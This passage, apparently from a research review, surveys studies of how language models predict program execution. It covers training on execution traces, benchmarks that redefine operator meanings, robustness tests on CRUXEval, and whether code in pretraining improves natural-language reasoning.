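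Rahmani attributes the errors to the tokenizer. The separator `-.` is a single token when it stands alone, but the tokenizer splits `a-.-.b` into `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, none of which is the separator's token. A model asked to split the text at `-.` must therefore know which characters each token contains. This explanation fits the errors, but testing it directly would require the same model with a different tokenizer. Nested functions also produce more unusual strings than single functions, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

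The third cause is that CWM can lose its place in long programs of very similar lines. Rahmani used programs in which every line reorders the values of five variables, as `a, b, c = b, c, a` does with three. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. The failure usually began when the model wrote the wrong next line, although the program was in its input, rather than when it miscalculated a state. Every later state was then wrong as well. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model got 90 percent of the 128-line programs right.

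### Traces that cover every input

A trace records one run on one input, so it can't show that a program works for all inputs or that the program never stops. Copet and colleagues tested whether CWM could tell if a program stops on every input, using 230 programs, half of which run forever on some input. CWM was right 94 percent of the time when it reasoned first, as was Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. When CWM had to answer immediately, it scored 37 percent, below the 50 percent it would get by always giving the same answer.

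Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of specific numbers. For example, the C line `if (x > 2) y = 10 / (x - 3);` sets y to 5 without error when x = 5. A symbolic executor treats x as unknown, records that the division happens only if x > 2, and finds that x = 3 meets this condition and causes a division by zero.

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, ran the symbolic execution tool Soteria on about a million C files from GitHub and obtained about 34,000 usable traces. Of these, 3,208 prove a bug that occurs on every possible input. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B on different selections of the traces and tested it on 500 C programs. For each program, the model had to decide whether a property holds, such as memory safety or termination, and half of the programs violate the property. "Thinking"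 in the table means that the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Additional training | Thinking | Right when the property holds | Right when it is violated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 90.7% | 49.4% | 70% |
| The 3,208 C files without traces | no | 87.4% | 40.2% | 64% |
| All traces | no | 83.8% | 39.9% | 62% |
| The 3,208 bug traces | no | 80.0% | 56.7% | 68% |
| None | yes | 85.4% | 48.0% | 67% |
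| The 3,208 bug traces | yes | 78.0% | 67.3% | 73% |

The second row is a control that most studies of traces lack. Training on more C code made the model worse, while training on traces of the same programs made it better at finding violations, so the improvement comes from the traces and not from extra training on C. Without thinking, however, the model lost more on correct programs than it gained on faulty ones. Every trace in its training data ended in a bug, which may simply have made it more likely to report one.

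That explanation is not enough when the model uses thinking. Much of the drop in accuracy on correct programs came from answers that ran out of tokens. Among answers that reached a verdict, the trained model judged 90.8 percent of correct programs correctly, compared with 91.2 percent for the original model without thinking, and its accuracy on faulty programs rose from 50.8 to 77.1 percent. It also improved at finding programs that never stop and threads that interfere with each other, neither of which Soteria checks for.

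The result depended on the format of the traces, which Bayer and colleagues had kept as Soteria's HTML output. With the same traces in plain text, detection with thinking enabled fell to 33.2 percent because almost half of the answers ended without a verdict. They tested the training on only one model.

### From predicting execution to writing code

Three studies have compared models trained with and without traces on both skills. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues made compact scratchpads 10 percent of a fine-tuning set. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, traced 1.3 million files in 14 languages and continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens that either included or excluded these traces. Each cell gives the score without traces, then with them.

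| Study | Predicting outputs (CRUXEval) | Writing or repairing code |
|---|---|---|
| Copet and colleagues | 44.6%, 73.9% | SWE-bench Verified: 18.6%, 18.4% |
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues | 36.4%, 38.8% | HumanEval: 56.7%, 58.5%; MBPP: 52.2%, 53.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 38.5%, 40.8% | HumanEval: 42.7%, 40.2%; MBPP: 31.0%, 38.6% |

Only the first study produced a large gain in prediction, and it used far more traces of ordinary Python than the second. No study shows a clear gain in writing code. The 7.6-point gain on MBPP is less impressive than it looks, because Gupta and colleagues found that their models' MBPP scores depend heavily on whether the training code uses the same naming habits as the test. Their model's score on a test of their own trace format rose from 0.75 to 12.10 out of 100 as it learned to imitate the format better, but little of this improvement carried over even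 to predicting outputs.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, reached the most negative conclusion. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to repair faulty programs. The training answers either included an explanation based on an execution trace in one of five formats or included no trace. A second round of fine-tuning covered writing code and predicting execution. They report that in seven of nine comparisons on writing code, the best model was one trained without traces.

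That count includes models that never saw the repair data, including the original models. A fairer comparison is with models trained on the same repairs without traces. Against those models, traces improved the code-writing score in 31 of 45 cases (five trace formats, three models, three benchmarks). The benefit depended on the model, with improvements in 5 of 15 cases for DeepSeek-Coder, 12 for Llama and 14 for Gemma. But the repair data itself had lowered scores, and traces recovered only a small part of the loss. Llama scored 73.7 percent on MBPP after training on code writing alone, 59.1 percent with repairs added, and at most 61.9 percent with both repairs and traces. Traces improved output prediction in only 6 of 15 cases. Attaching traces to repairs evidently teaches a model much less about execution than training it to predict millions of traces.

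A model can also use its skill at prediction while it writes. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, had models test their own programs without running them. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on traces retold in English. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 48.5 to 75.5 percent on CRUXEval outputs, with no loss on other coding tests.
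2. Use reinforcement learning to train it both to solve competition problems and to predict what given solutions print.
3. Have the model write a solution, predict its output on the sample tests in the problem, compare this with the expected output, and submit or rewrite the solution. It may write up to ten versions.

They applied the last two steps to CWM, which had already trained on traces, and compared the result with a version of CWM trained further only on solving problems. They also let the model see the true test results instead of its own predictions.

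| Method | CodeContests problems solved | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no testing | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Predicted test results | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Real test results | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Simulation gave about half the benefit of running the tests. On CodeContests, the model corrected a wrong solution for 10.4 percent of the problems and broke a correct one for 5.0 percent, as judged by hidden tests.

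Without the training, the procedure lowered success rates. The original CWM's rate fell by 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3-32B's fell by 10.6 and 20.1. Maimon and colleagues observed that these models had difficulty predicting the outputs and did not use the feedback. The original CWM had been trained on more than 120 million traced functions but correctly predicted the output of its own CodeContests solutions only 57.7 percent of the time. After the reinforcement learning, it did so 80.2 percent of the time.

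Training on traces of simple functions is therefore not enough. The model also needs practice predicting the results of programs like the ones it writes, and a procedure for rewriting a program when the predicted result is wrong. Running the tests is more accurate when an interpreter is available. Simulation is more useful when a program is incomplete, lacks a dependency, or takes hours to run, although Rahmani's results suggest that a model following every line of a very long run would lose track.

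Copet and colleagues also show a few early examples of a more direct use. They gave CWM a description of a function, or some assertions about it, but not its code. The model predicted a trace for the missing function, line by line, and then assembled the function from the lines in the trace.

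## When familiar symbols are given new meanings

Every trace in Code World Model's training data follows the ordinary rules of Python. A model that predicts such traces well may be applying those rules, or it may have learned what usually follows an expression like `6+1`. Both methods give the same answer on ordinary programs. To tell them apart, a researcher can write out the full rules of a language, change some of them, and give the model the changed rules along with a program. A model that applies the rules in its prompt gets the new answer, while one that relies on the associations between symbols and results it formed in pretraining gets the old one. Jin and Rinard also changed the rules, but only to check what a probe could read from hidden states, and their model never saw the new rules.

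### A plus sign that subtracts

A formal semantics is a list of rules, each of which determines one small step of a program's execution. Here is the rule for addition, with a changed version below it:

```
ordinary rule:   if v3 = v1 + v2,  then  ⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩ → v3
changed rule:    if v3 = v1 − v2,  then  ⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩ → v3
```

The σ stands for the program state, and the arrow for one step of execution. The `+` between the angle brackets is just a mark in the program's text. The condition before it determines what the mark does. Take a program that sets x to 3 and then computes `(x*2)+1`:

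| Step | Ordinary rules | With the changed rule for `+` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `(x*2)+1` | `(x*2)+1` |
| Look up x | `(3*2)+1` | `(3*2)+1` |
| Multiply | `6+1` | `6+1` |
| Apply the rule for `+` | 7 | 5 |

A model that answers 7 under the changed rule has looked up the variable and multiplied correctly but failed to follow its instructions at the last step. Symbols can also change meaning in real programs. For example, Python lets programmers define what `+` does for a new type of object, and they can make it subtract.

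### Two sets of rules and eleven models

PLSemanticsBench, the benchmark in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, applies this test to C\*, a small version of C with whole-number variables, `if`, `while`, `break`, `continue` and `halt`. The researchers wrote the language's rules in two forms. Small-step semantics (S) has 78 rules, including three for addition, which simplify the left side, simplify the right side, and add the two. The K form, named after a software framework for defining languages, has 36 rules and needs only one for addition, because the framework simplifies both sides automatically.

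They then changed the rules in two ways:

- **Swapped symbols.** Pairs of operators exchange meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, "and" with "or". The example above then gives 0, since `3*2` means 3 divided by 2, which is 1 in whole numbers, and `1+1` means 1 minus 1.
- **Unknown symbols.** Letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. The model has no habit to overcome, but only the rules can tell it what a symbol does.

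The researchers first checked that the models could read the notation. Models had to match an English description to one of five rules, and a rule to one of five descriptions. Most models were nearly perfect. The main task was to predict the final value of every variable in 162 programs, which people had adapted from coding problems and which had a median length of 19 lines. The variables had random names, so the names gave no hints about what a program was for.

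Seven of the eleven models reason at length before answering. The table covers seven of the eleven and shows the percentage of programs for which each model got every final value right. "Distilled" models learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules, K | Swapped, K | Unknown, K | Swapped, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 98 |
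| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 63 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 7 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 3 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 80 | 88 | 2 | 58 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to write out its reasoning | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 | 2 |

The distilled Llama is the clearest example. It got 88 percent of the programs right under ordinary rules, 58 percent when the operators were letters it had rarely seen, and 2 percent when the operators swapped meanings. If it could not apply new rules, it should have done at least as badly with the rare letters as with the swapped operators. It often applied new rules, but almost never when a familiar symbol suggested a different answer.

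The form of the rules also mattered, but the better form depended on the model. With swapped symbols, QwQ scored 71 percent with K rules and 7 percent with S rules, while o3-mini did better with S. Each model's knowledge of C was the same in both cases. Written reasoning did not stop Llama 3.3 from using the symbols' familiar meanings. It raised the model's score from 29 to 75 percent under ordinary K rules but left it at 3 or 4 percent under swapped ones.

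One objection is that tokenizers split the rare letters into several pieces, which lengthens the median short program from 81 to 142 tokens. The researchers repeated the test with single-token symbols, and accuracy did not improve. But they ran this check only on GPT-4o-mini, which scored so poorly with unknown symbols that a small effect of tokenization would be hard to see.

### Longer programs and complete traces

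The benchmark has two harder sets. A language model translated 165 programs from C++, with a median of 106 lines, and a fuzzer generated another 165 at random, with a median of 794 lines. On the fuzzer's programs, under K rules:

| Model | Ordinary | Swapped | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 26 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| QwQ 32B | 16 | 0 | 3 |

Before any symbols were swapped, the greater length of the fuzzer programs lowered Gemini's score from 100 to 69 percent. Swapping lowered it by another 43 points, compared with only 3 on the short programs. Part of this larger drop comes from errors accumulating over more assignments. The median short program executes 9 assignments and the median fuzzer program 86, so if Gemini made swap errors at a constant rate per assignment, a 3 percent loss would grow to about 25 percent and leave its score at roughly 52 percent,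 but it scored 26. Fuzzer programs probably also contain more swapped symbols per assignment, in long expressions and deeply nested conditions, and one wrong comparison can make the rest of the run follow the wrong branch.

A further task required the complete trace, with every rule and every intermediate state in order. Even on the short programs, seven of the eleven models never produced a correct trace. Gemini got 25 percent right with K rules and 32 percent with S rules. Its S-rule score was 35 percent, the highest in the study, with both swapped and unknown symbols. Since changing the symbols didn't lower that score, habit can't explain the failures. The scoring is also strict. A median trace has 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 94.5 percent of the time, independently, would complete 32 percent of such traces.

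When the researchers chose programs whose state stays the same until the last step and asked only for the list of rules, Gemini was right 90 to 99 percent of the time across all six conditions, and GPT-5-mini was right 80 to 92 percent of the time. Both models could choose rules well, and Gemini's main difficulty was choosing many in a row without a mistake.

### A verdict instead of a trace

If long answers are the problem, a short answer should help. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave models the same rules and asked only whether a program is valid and, if not, which rule it breaks. They took 491 valid C\* programs and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and an undeclared variable.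 They tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are the three strongest, with K rules:

| Model | Short programs: ordinary | Swapped | Unknown | Fuzzer programs: ordinary | Swapped | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 89 | 58 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with written reasoning | 99 | 79 | 91 | 88 | 54 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with written reasoning | 99 | 81 | 72 | 73 | 48 | 24 |

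Across all the models, unknown symbols lowered scores more than swapped ones on short programs, with a median loss of 32 points against 19. The faults being tested explain much of the apparent contradiction with PLSemanticsBench. Swapping the operators changes only one of the five faults, division by zero, which the program now writes with `*`. The words `break` and `continue`, the remainder sign and the rules for declaring variables all stay the same. A model that ignored the swapped rules would therefore miss one program in six and score about 83 percent. The three models in the table scored 77 to 81, and 71 to 78 with S rules, which is no better than ignoring the rules. Marinov and colleagues also found that swapping reduced detection of division by zero in particular.

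Unknown symbols, by contrast, also replace `break` and `continue`, and the models' ability to spot the two faults involving them fell the most. With K rules, unknown symbols hardly affected DeepSeek-Qwen 32B. It could follow the rules, but it lost 22 points when familiar symbols were given new meanings.

Some errors in this study have little to do with meaning. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly identified a remainder by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer counted as wrong.

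### Small changes to a familiar benchmark

A model's habits can also be tied to a particular set of test questions. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) kept Python's rules but changed the programs and inputs in CRUXEval's output-prediction test. They gave each of 684 functions ten new inputs. Separately, they rewrote the code without changing what it does, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and replaced the variable names with common but unrelated ones.

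| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | New names | Functions with all inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 57.9% | 66.1% | 33.5% |

GPT-5.2 lost 20 to 24 points whatever the researchers changed. When they added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, its score on the original inputs fell from 99 to 76.2 percent, the same as on the new ones. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 had begun to predict errors that do not occur, but this accounted for only about 4 points of the drop. The most likely explanation is that the model remembered many of the published answers and the published prompt helped it retrieve them. If so, it could work out between 76 and 80 percent of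 the answers itself.

The researchers did not test for memorization, but they suggest that GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, generalises better because compression reduced its overfitting. They also used the companies' default interface settings, which affect how much a model reasons before it answers, so differences in settings may partly explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and the other two.

Their test of crashes used 834 inputs that make a function stop with an error. With the standard CRUXEval prompt, which asks for an output value and does not mention errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error 14.8 percent of the time. Adding one instruction to report errors and one example raised its accuracy to 80.6 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 48.6 to 98.2 percent. The models evidently could already predict when Python code crashes, but had been answering the question as the prompt framed it.

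### Predicting a run and redirecting it

*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tests models on DexBench, a benchmark with two questions about each of 445 Python functions. The first is which lines run on a given input, and the second is how to change that input so that the program reaches a branch it skipped. For `if x > 2: return 10`, a model given x = 1 should answer that the `return` does not run, and could then change x to 3. The functions come from CRUXEval, HumanEval and the more complex PythonSaga. The table shows the percentage correct on the first attempt for HumanEval and PythonSaga.

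| Model | HumanEval: lines | New input | Both | PythonSaga: lines | New input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 | 59.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 |
| Grok-4 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 93.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.0 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 36.2 | 83.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 69.0 | 41.0 | 6.4 | 57.4 | 4.3 |

Hasanov and colleagues consider success on both questions a better measure of causal understanding than either score alone. But for the three strongest models, the share of functions with both answers right is within two points of the product of the two separate scores. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 69.0 percent on HumanEval, and it would be expected to score 69.7 if its successes on the two questions were unrelated. A model that understood some functions and not others would tend to pass or fail both questions on the same function, so its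 combined score would be higher than the product. These failures look more like errors scattered across functions.

The two questions also differ in difficulty. An answer to the first is correct only if the model lists every line exactly, which becomes harder in long functions, whereas the second may have many correct answers because different inputs can reach the missing branch. Llama 3.2 3B never listed the lines correctly but found a suitable input for 21 percent of the HumanEval functions.

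### Models of late 2026

The models above date from 2024 to early 2026, and most are no longer among the best. The closest test of current models is *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026), which defines two small languages and supplies the rules of each. The first replaces operators with unusual symbols, so that `□` adds and `△` multiplies. The second uses the same symbols and also reverses control flow. Its loop, `while_in`, repeats as long as its test is false, so a loop that tests whether x is less than 2 stops at once if x starts at 0.

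Each model executed 100 pairs of programs in each language, and a pair counted as correct only if both outputs were right. The researchers also compared the rules each model reported using with the rules that actually applied. They counted how often each rule appeared and ignored the order. A perfect match scored 100.

| Model | Outputs right: new symbols | Outputs right: reversed control flow too | Rules match: new symbols | Rules match: reversed control flow too |
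|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 99% | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 93% | 99.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 91% | 97.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 73% | 95.4 | 87.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 55% | 93.8 | 58.8 |

Reversing control flow barely changed GPT-6.1 Sol's score but lowered GLM-5.3's by 17 points. Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B usually gave the right output but often listed the wrong rules, so a correct answer doesn't reliably show that a model followed the rules in the way it reports.

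This is a gentler test than swapping `+` and `-`, because the unusual name `while_in` is a clue that something is different, whereas a swapped `+` looks like any other. Wang and colleagues also did not run the same programs in ordinary notation, so the scores do not show how much the new symbols lowered performance.

They then asked models for proofs. Given two programs that always do the same thing, a model had to split both into fragments, state what is true before and after each pair of fragments, and combine these claims into a proof that software can check. Without that structure, a correct verdict can rest on a false claim. In one example, a loop draws a row of a fractal image. The original program resets x and y at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but argued that x and y have the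 same values in both programs every time the outer loop begins. In one run, at the start of the second pixel, x is 0 in the original and 5 in the optimised version.

Every pair in the benchmark was equivalent, so a model could get full marks for its verdicts by always answering yes. The proofs separate the models much better:

| Model | Verdict right | Proof accepted, first attempt | Proof accepted, after feedback from the checker |
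|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |

The first-attempt scores partly measure formatting, since 58 of Opus's 200 first attempts were malformed. The acceptance rates can also overstate how much a model proved, because it may leave a claim unproved for an automatic solver to check. In the first proofs that the checker accepted, such claims covered 16 percent of the program statements for Sol and 94 percent for Luna, which in effect stated that the two programs mostly matched and left the solver to confirm it.

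### Missing knowledge, habit or length

Models have gaps in knowledge even under ordinary rules. In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which functions call which others when a program runs, using 2,129 real programs in Python, JavaScript and Java. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an F1 score of 72.9, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 60.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 31.8. Two of Opus's three main types of error concerned meaning. It listed calls in branches that never ran, and it picked methods by an object's declared type when the actual type determines the call. The third concerned format, as it gave a class name where the answer key expected a function.

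A lack of knowledge can't explain why the distilled Llama did so much worse with swapped operators than with unknown letters, but a habit of reading operators with their usual meanings can. If stronger models are better at overriding that habit, it also explains why the effect was small in Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs and large in weaker models. Habit does not explain the failures on complete traces, which were just as common under ordinary rules.

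The length of a run explains those failures better. Across the 14 models that Spiess and colleagues tested, accuracy was 58.5 percent on runs with at most one decision, such as a loop test or an `if`, and 33.7 percent on runs with more than 27. Most of those models are small, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline. Results on the fuzzer programs show that longer runs also make models more likely to fall back on a symbol's old meaning, because each step is another chance to use it.

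Training on execution traces could help or hurt a model when symbols are redefined. It gives the model practice in applying rules step by step, but every trace also uses `+` in its ordinary sense. PLSemanticsBench did not include a trace-trained model, and the leading models of late 2026 have not yet been tested on its swapped operators. GPT-6.1 Sol's results with reversed loops suggest it would handle swapped operators well in short programs.

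All these tests also require the model to execute the programs itself. An agent given the C\* rules could instead write an interpreter in which `+` subtracts and run every program through it, so it would have to read each rule correctly only once. The strongest agents did something similar in *EsoLang-Bench*, where they wrote Python translators for two of the languages.

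## Does code in pretraining improve reasoning in natural language?

To predict what a program does, a model has to carry values through many steps, as it does when solving a word problem in English. In December 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot suggested in an online essay that training on code had taught OpenAI's "-002" models, now usually called GPT-3.5, to reason. These models reasoned better than the earlier "-001" series. As Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) recount in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Fu, Peng and Khot credited code at least in part for chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before an answer), the use of information from far back in a text, and complex reasoning in general.

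Code in pretraining could plausibly improve reasoning in natural language, because a program solves a problem in small explicit steps and its lines depend on one another over long distances. In `total`, for example, the last line returns a variable that the first line of the body created. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, argue that a model trained on such text may learn to reason in steps and to connect distant facts.

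### Why finished models cannot settle the question

OpenAI did not publish what else changed between the two series, so their scores can't show what code contributed. Open models are only a little better for this purpose. Code Llama and CodeGemma are Llama 2 and Gemma with further training on code, so each has trained on more data in total than its base model. Comparing two models also can't show whether 10 percent code is better than 40 percent.

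Comparisons of finished models also give conflicting results. Petty and colleagues cite one in which models trained on code were better at tracking what happens to the things a text mentions, and another in which they were better at learning grammatical patterns from examples in the prompt. In a third, which used tests from cognitive psychology, code made no difference. To settle this, researchers have to train models that differ only in the mix of code and natural language in their training data.

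### Python added to a Chinese model

Ma and colleagues trained CodePanGu, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained on 100 gigabytes of similar text.

| Test | Text only | Text and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Logic exam questions | 36.4% | 40.9% |
| Questions from China's bar exam | 27.0% | 28.7% |
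| School science | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| Analogies from the civil service exam | 32.2% | 36.1% |
| Judging whether Python code answers a question | 47.0% | 50.5% |

The model trained on Python did better on every test, but the differences are small. The two logic scores match 8 and 9 right answers out of 22, so that gain may come from a single question. Only the analogies show a clear gain outside programming. On a reading comprehension test, in which the model extracts an answer from a paragraph, the F1 score fell from 15.3 to 8.7.

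The researchers also tested chains of thought by including written reasoning with the question, which greatly helped both models. On analogies, the text-only model rose to 69.6 percent and the code model to 72.8, so the code model's lead shrank from 3.9 points to 3.3. On science, its lead grew from 0.1 to 1.5 points. This is a weak test of the conjecture about GPT-3.5, because the models only had to read the reasoning, while GPT-3.5 wrote its own.

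The two models differ in more than code. Petty and colleagues estimate that CodePanGu trained on about 42 billion tokens and PanGu on about 26.5 billion. CodePanGu's vocabulary has 130,044 tokens, compared with PanGu's 40,000, and some training settings differ. Any of these differences could produce a gain of one to four points.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model should meet code early. Varying the order in pretraining would have cost too much, so they varied it during instruction tuning, a later stage in which a model learns to follow requests. They compared three schedules with the same total amount of code. One fell from 50 percent code to 30, one rose from 30 to 50, and one stayed constant. Starting with more code gave the best scores on logic and on both programming tests, but the worst on science and analogies. The difference on logic is again tiny, with 9 questions answered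 correctly against 7 for the constant schedule. These results provide little evidence about when code should enter pretraining.

### Replacing text with code or adding code to it

Petty and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of code from the effect of more data. They trained models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of English web text and public code from GitHub. The code mixture m determines how many tokens of each kind a model sees:

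```
N_code = m · N_total
N_lang = (1 − m) · N_total
```

In the competitive setting, N_total is always 132 billion tokens, so every token of code replaces one of English. The code mixture goes from 0 to 90 percent. In the additive setting, N_lang is always 132 billion and code comes on top, which makes the total

```
N_total = N_lang / (1 − m)
```

Code makes up at most 50 percent of the training mixture here. At that proportion, an additive model trains on 132 billion tokens each of English and code, while a competitive model trains on 66 billion of each.

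Each setting controls for something the other does not. The competitive models all train on the same number of tokens, but one with 90 percent code may fail a test only because it has seen too little English. The additive models all see the same amount of English, but those with more code also train for longer, so the researchers trained text-only models with the same total number of tokens as each additive model. They repeated every combination with five random starting points.

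To summarise the results, they fitted a straight line to each test's scores:

```
accuracy = α + β · m
```

The slope β is the predicted change in accuracy between a model trained on no code and one trained only on code. A slope of 20 points therefore means a predicted gain of 10 points at 50 percent code.

### Gains on structured output and losses on English

Some of the tests measure whether a model can combine familiar pieces in new ways. In COGS-vf, the researchers fine-tuned each model to translate English sentences into logical forms. "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes:

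```
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))
```

The test sentences use known words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as a subject when the model has only seen it as an object. They also use known phrases in new positions, such as "on the bed" attached to the subject. In another test, the model has to turn active English sentences into passive ones. The remaining tests in the table come from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, and the models answered them without fine-tuning or examples.

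| Test | Slope when code replaces text | Slope when code is added |
|---|---|---|
| Logical forms, known phrases in new positions | +14.7 | +16.5 |
| Logical forms, known words in new roles | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Arithmetic with five-digit numbers | +12.1 | +39.7 |
| Arithmetic with one-digit numbers | +6.2 | +17.2 |
| Active to passive sentences | −41.6 | −26.3 |
| Meaning of a word part that several words share | −9.3 | −4.9 |
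| General knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 |
| Reasoning about fantasy situations | −4.7 | −6.2 |
| Implicature (working out an indirect yes or no) | −1.3 | +0.6 |

The clearest gain from code is on phrases in new positions. According to the fitted lines, an additive model with 50 percent code gets 24 percent of these sentences right, while a text-only model with the same number of tokens gets 15 percent. The small gain on known words isn't specific to code, since the same amount of extra English had almost the same effect (+2.4).

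Petty and colleagues tested whether the code-trained models simply wrote fewer malformed answers, since both code and logical forms need matching brackets. They counted the outputs with balanced brackets. More code noticeably raised that share only for phrases in new positions in the additive setting, with a slope of 4.9 points. Elsewhere the share stayed flat or fell. They conclude that code helped the models assign words to the right roles. Bracket matching may still explain part of the gain, because the text-only models in the additive setting became worse at it. At 50 percent code, the fitted lines put the code-trained models about 6 points ahead on balanced brackets and 10 points ahead on correct answers.

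In arithmetic, the benefit of code grew with the number of digits. When code replaced text, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50 percent code and then tended to fall, so a straight line describes these results poorly. The models only had to choose an answer from a list, not calculate it. The paper's example question is 68824 times 42716, and the wrong options include "banana" and "house". A model could do better on such questions by learning what a large product looks like.

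Accuracy fell most on passive sentences. The researchers suggest that a model with a smaller share of English in its training data learns weaker habits for handling English. A shortage of English can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when the amount of English stayed the same. Adding more English lowered accuracy too, though by less. When code makes up half of the tokens, the fitted lines predict an accuracy of 64 percent for models trained with code and 82 percent for text-only models trained for the same length.

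Petty and colleagues also list implicature among the tasks that code harms, but the slopes for implicature are close to zero and have opposite signs. The paper's R² values are highest for the flattest lines, the reverse of the usual pattern, so they probably give the share of variation that each line leaves unexplained. If so, when code replaces text, the proportion of code explains 59 percent of the variation for phrases in new positions, 28 percent for passive sentences, 25 percent for general knowledge and 3 percent for implicature.

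### More variance, but no clear rise in the average

The tests in the table are ones that Petty and colleagues picked out because code had a visible effect on them. To find out whether code helps in general, they analysed all the BigBench tasks except those about code:

1. For each task, fit a line and record its slope.
2. Shuffle the code mixtures among the results of each task and fit the lines again. These slopes show what chance alone produces.
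3. Compare the real slopes with the shuffled ones by their mean, variance, skew, and upper and lower quartiles.
4. Pool both sets, split the pool at random 10,000 times, and count how often a random split differs as much as the real one.

For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, two of the five measures differed significantly. The variance of the slopes was larger (p = 0.0002), so code moved scores up and down more than chance would. The upper quartile was higher (p = 0.006), so the tasks that gained from code gained more than they would by chance. The mean did not differ significantly. The researchers report broadly similar results for the other conditions.

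They write in their discussion that code tends to improve BigBench performance in aggregate at a statistically significant level, and that chatbot developers should use more code than popular training collections such as The Pile contain. The tests support the narrower conclusion that some tasks clearly benefit from code, but a task chosen at random may well not.

### How much code is best

Petty and colleagues' closest comparison is with *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) by Aryabumi and colleagues, who also kept the total amount of data constant and trained models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. According to Petty and colleagues, performance on natural-language tasks in that study declined when code made up more than 25 percent of the training data, and world knowledge declined as the share of code increased. These results broadly agree with Petty and colleagues' own.

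An earlier experiment found a higher limit. Developers of large models such as Google's PaLM already included some code but had not published tests of whether it helped with English. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) asked whether code could make up for a shortage of English text. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replaced different amounts of the English with Python, and tested the models on 19 language tasks. Replacing up to half of the English did not change the average score, but the score fell quickly when they replaced more.

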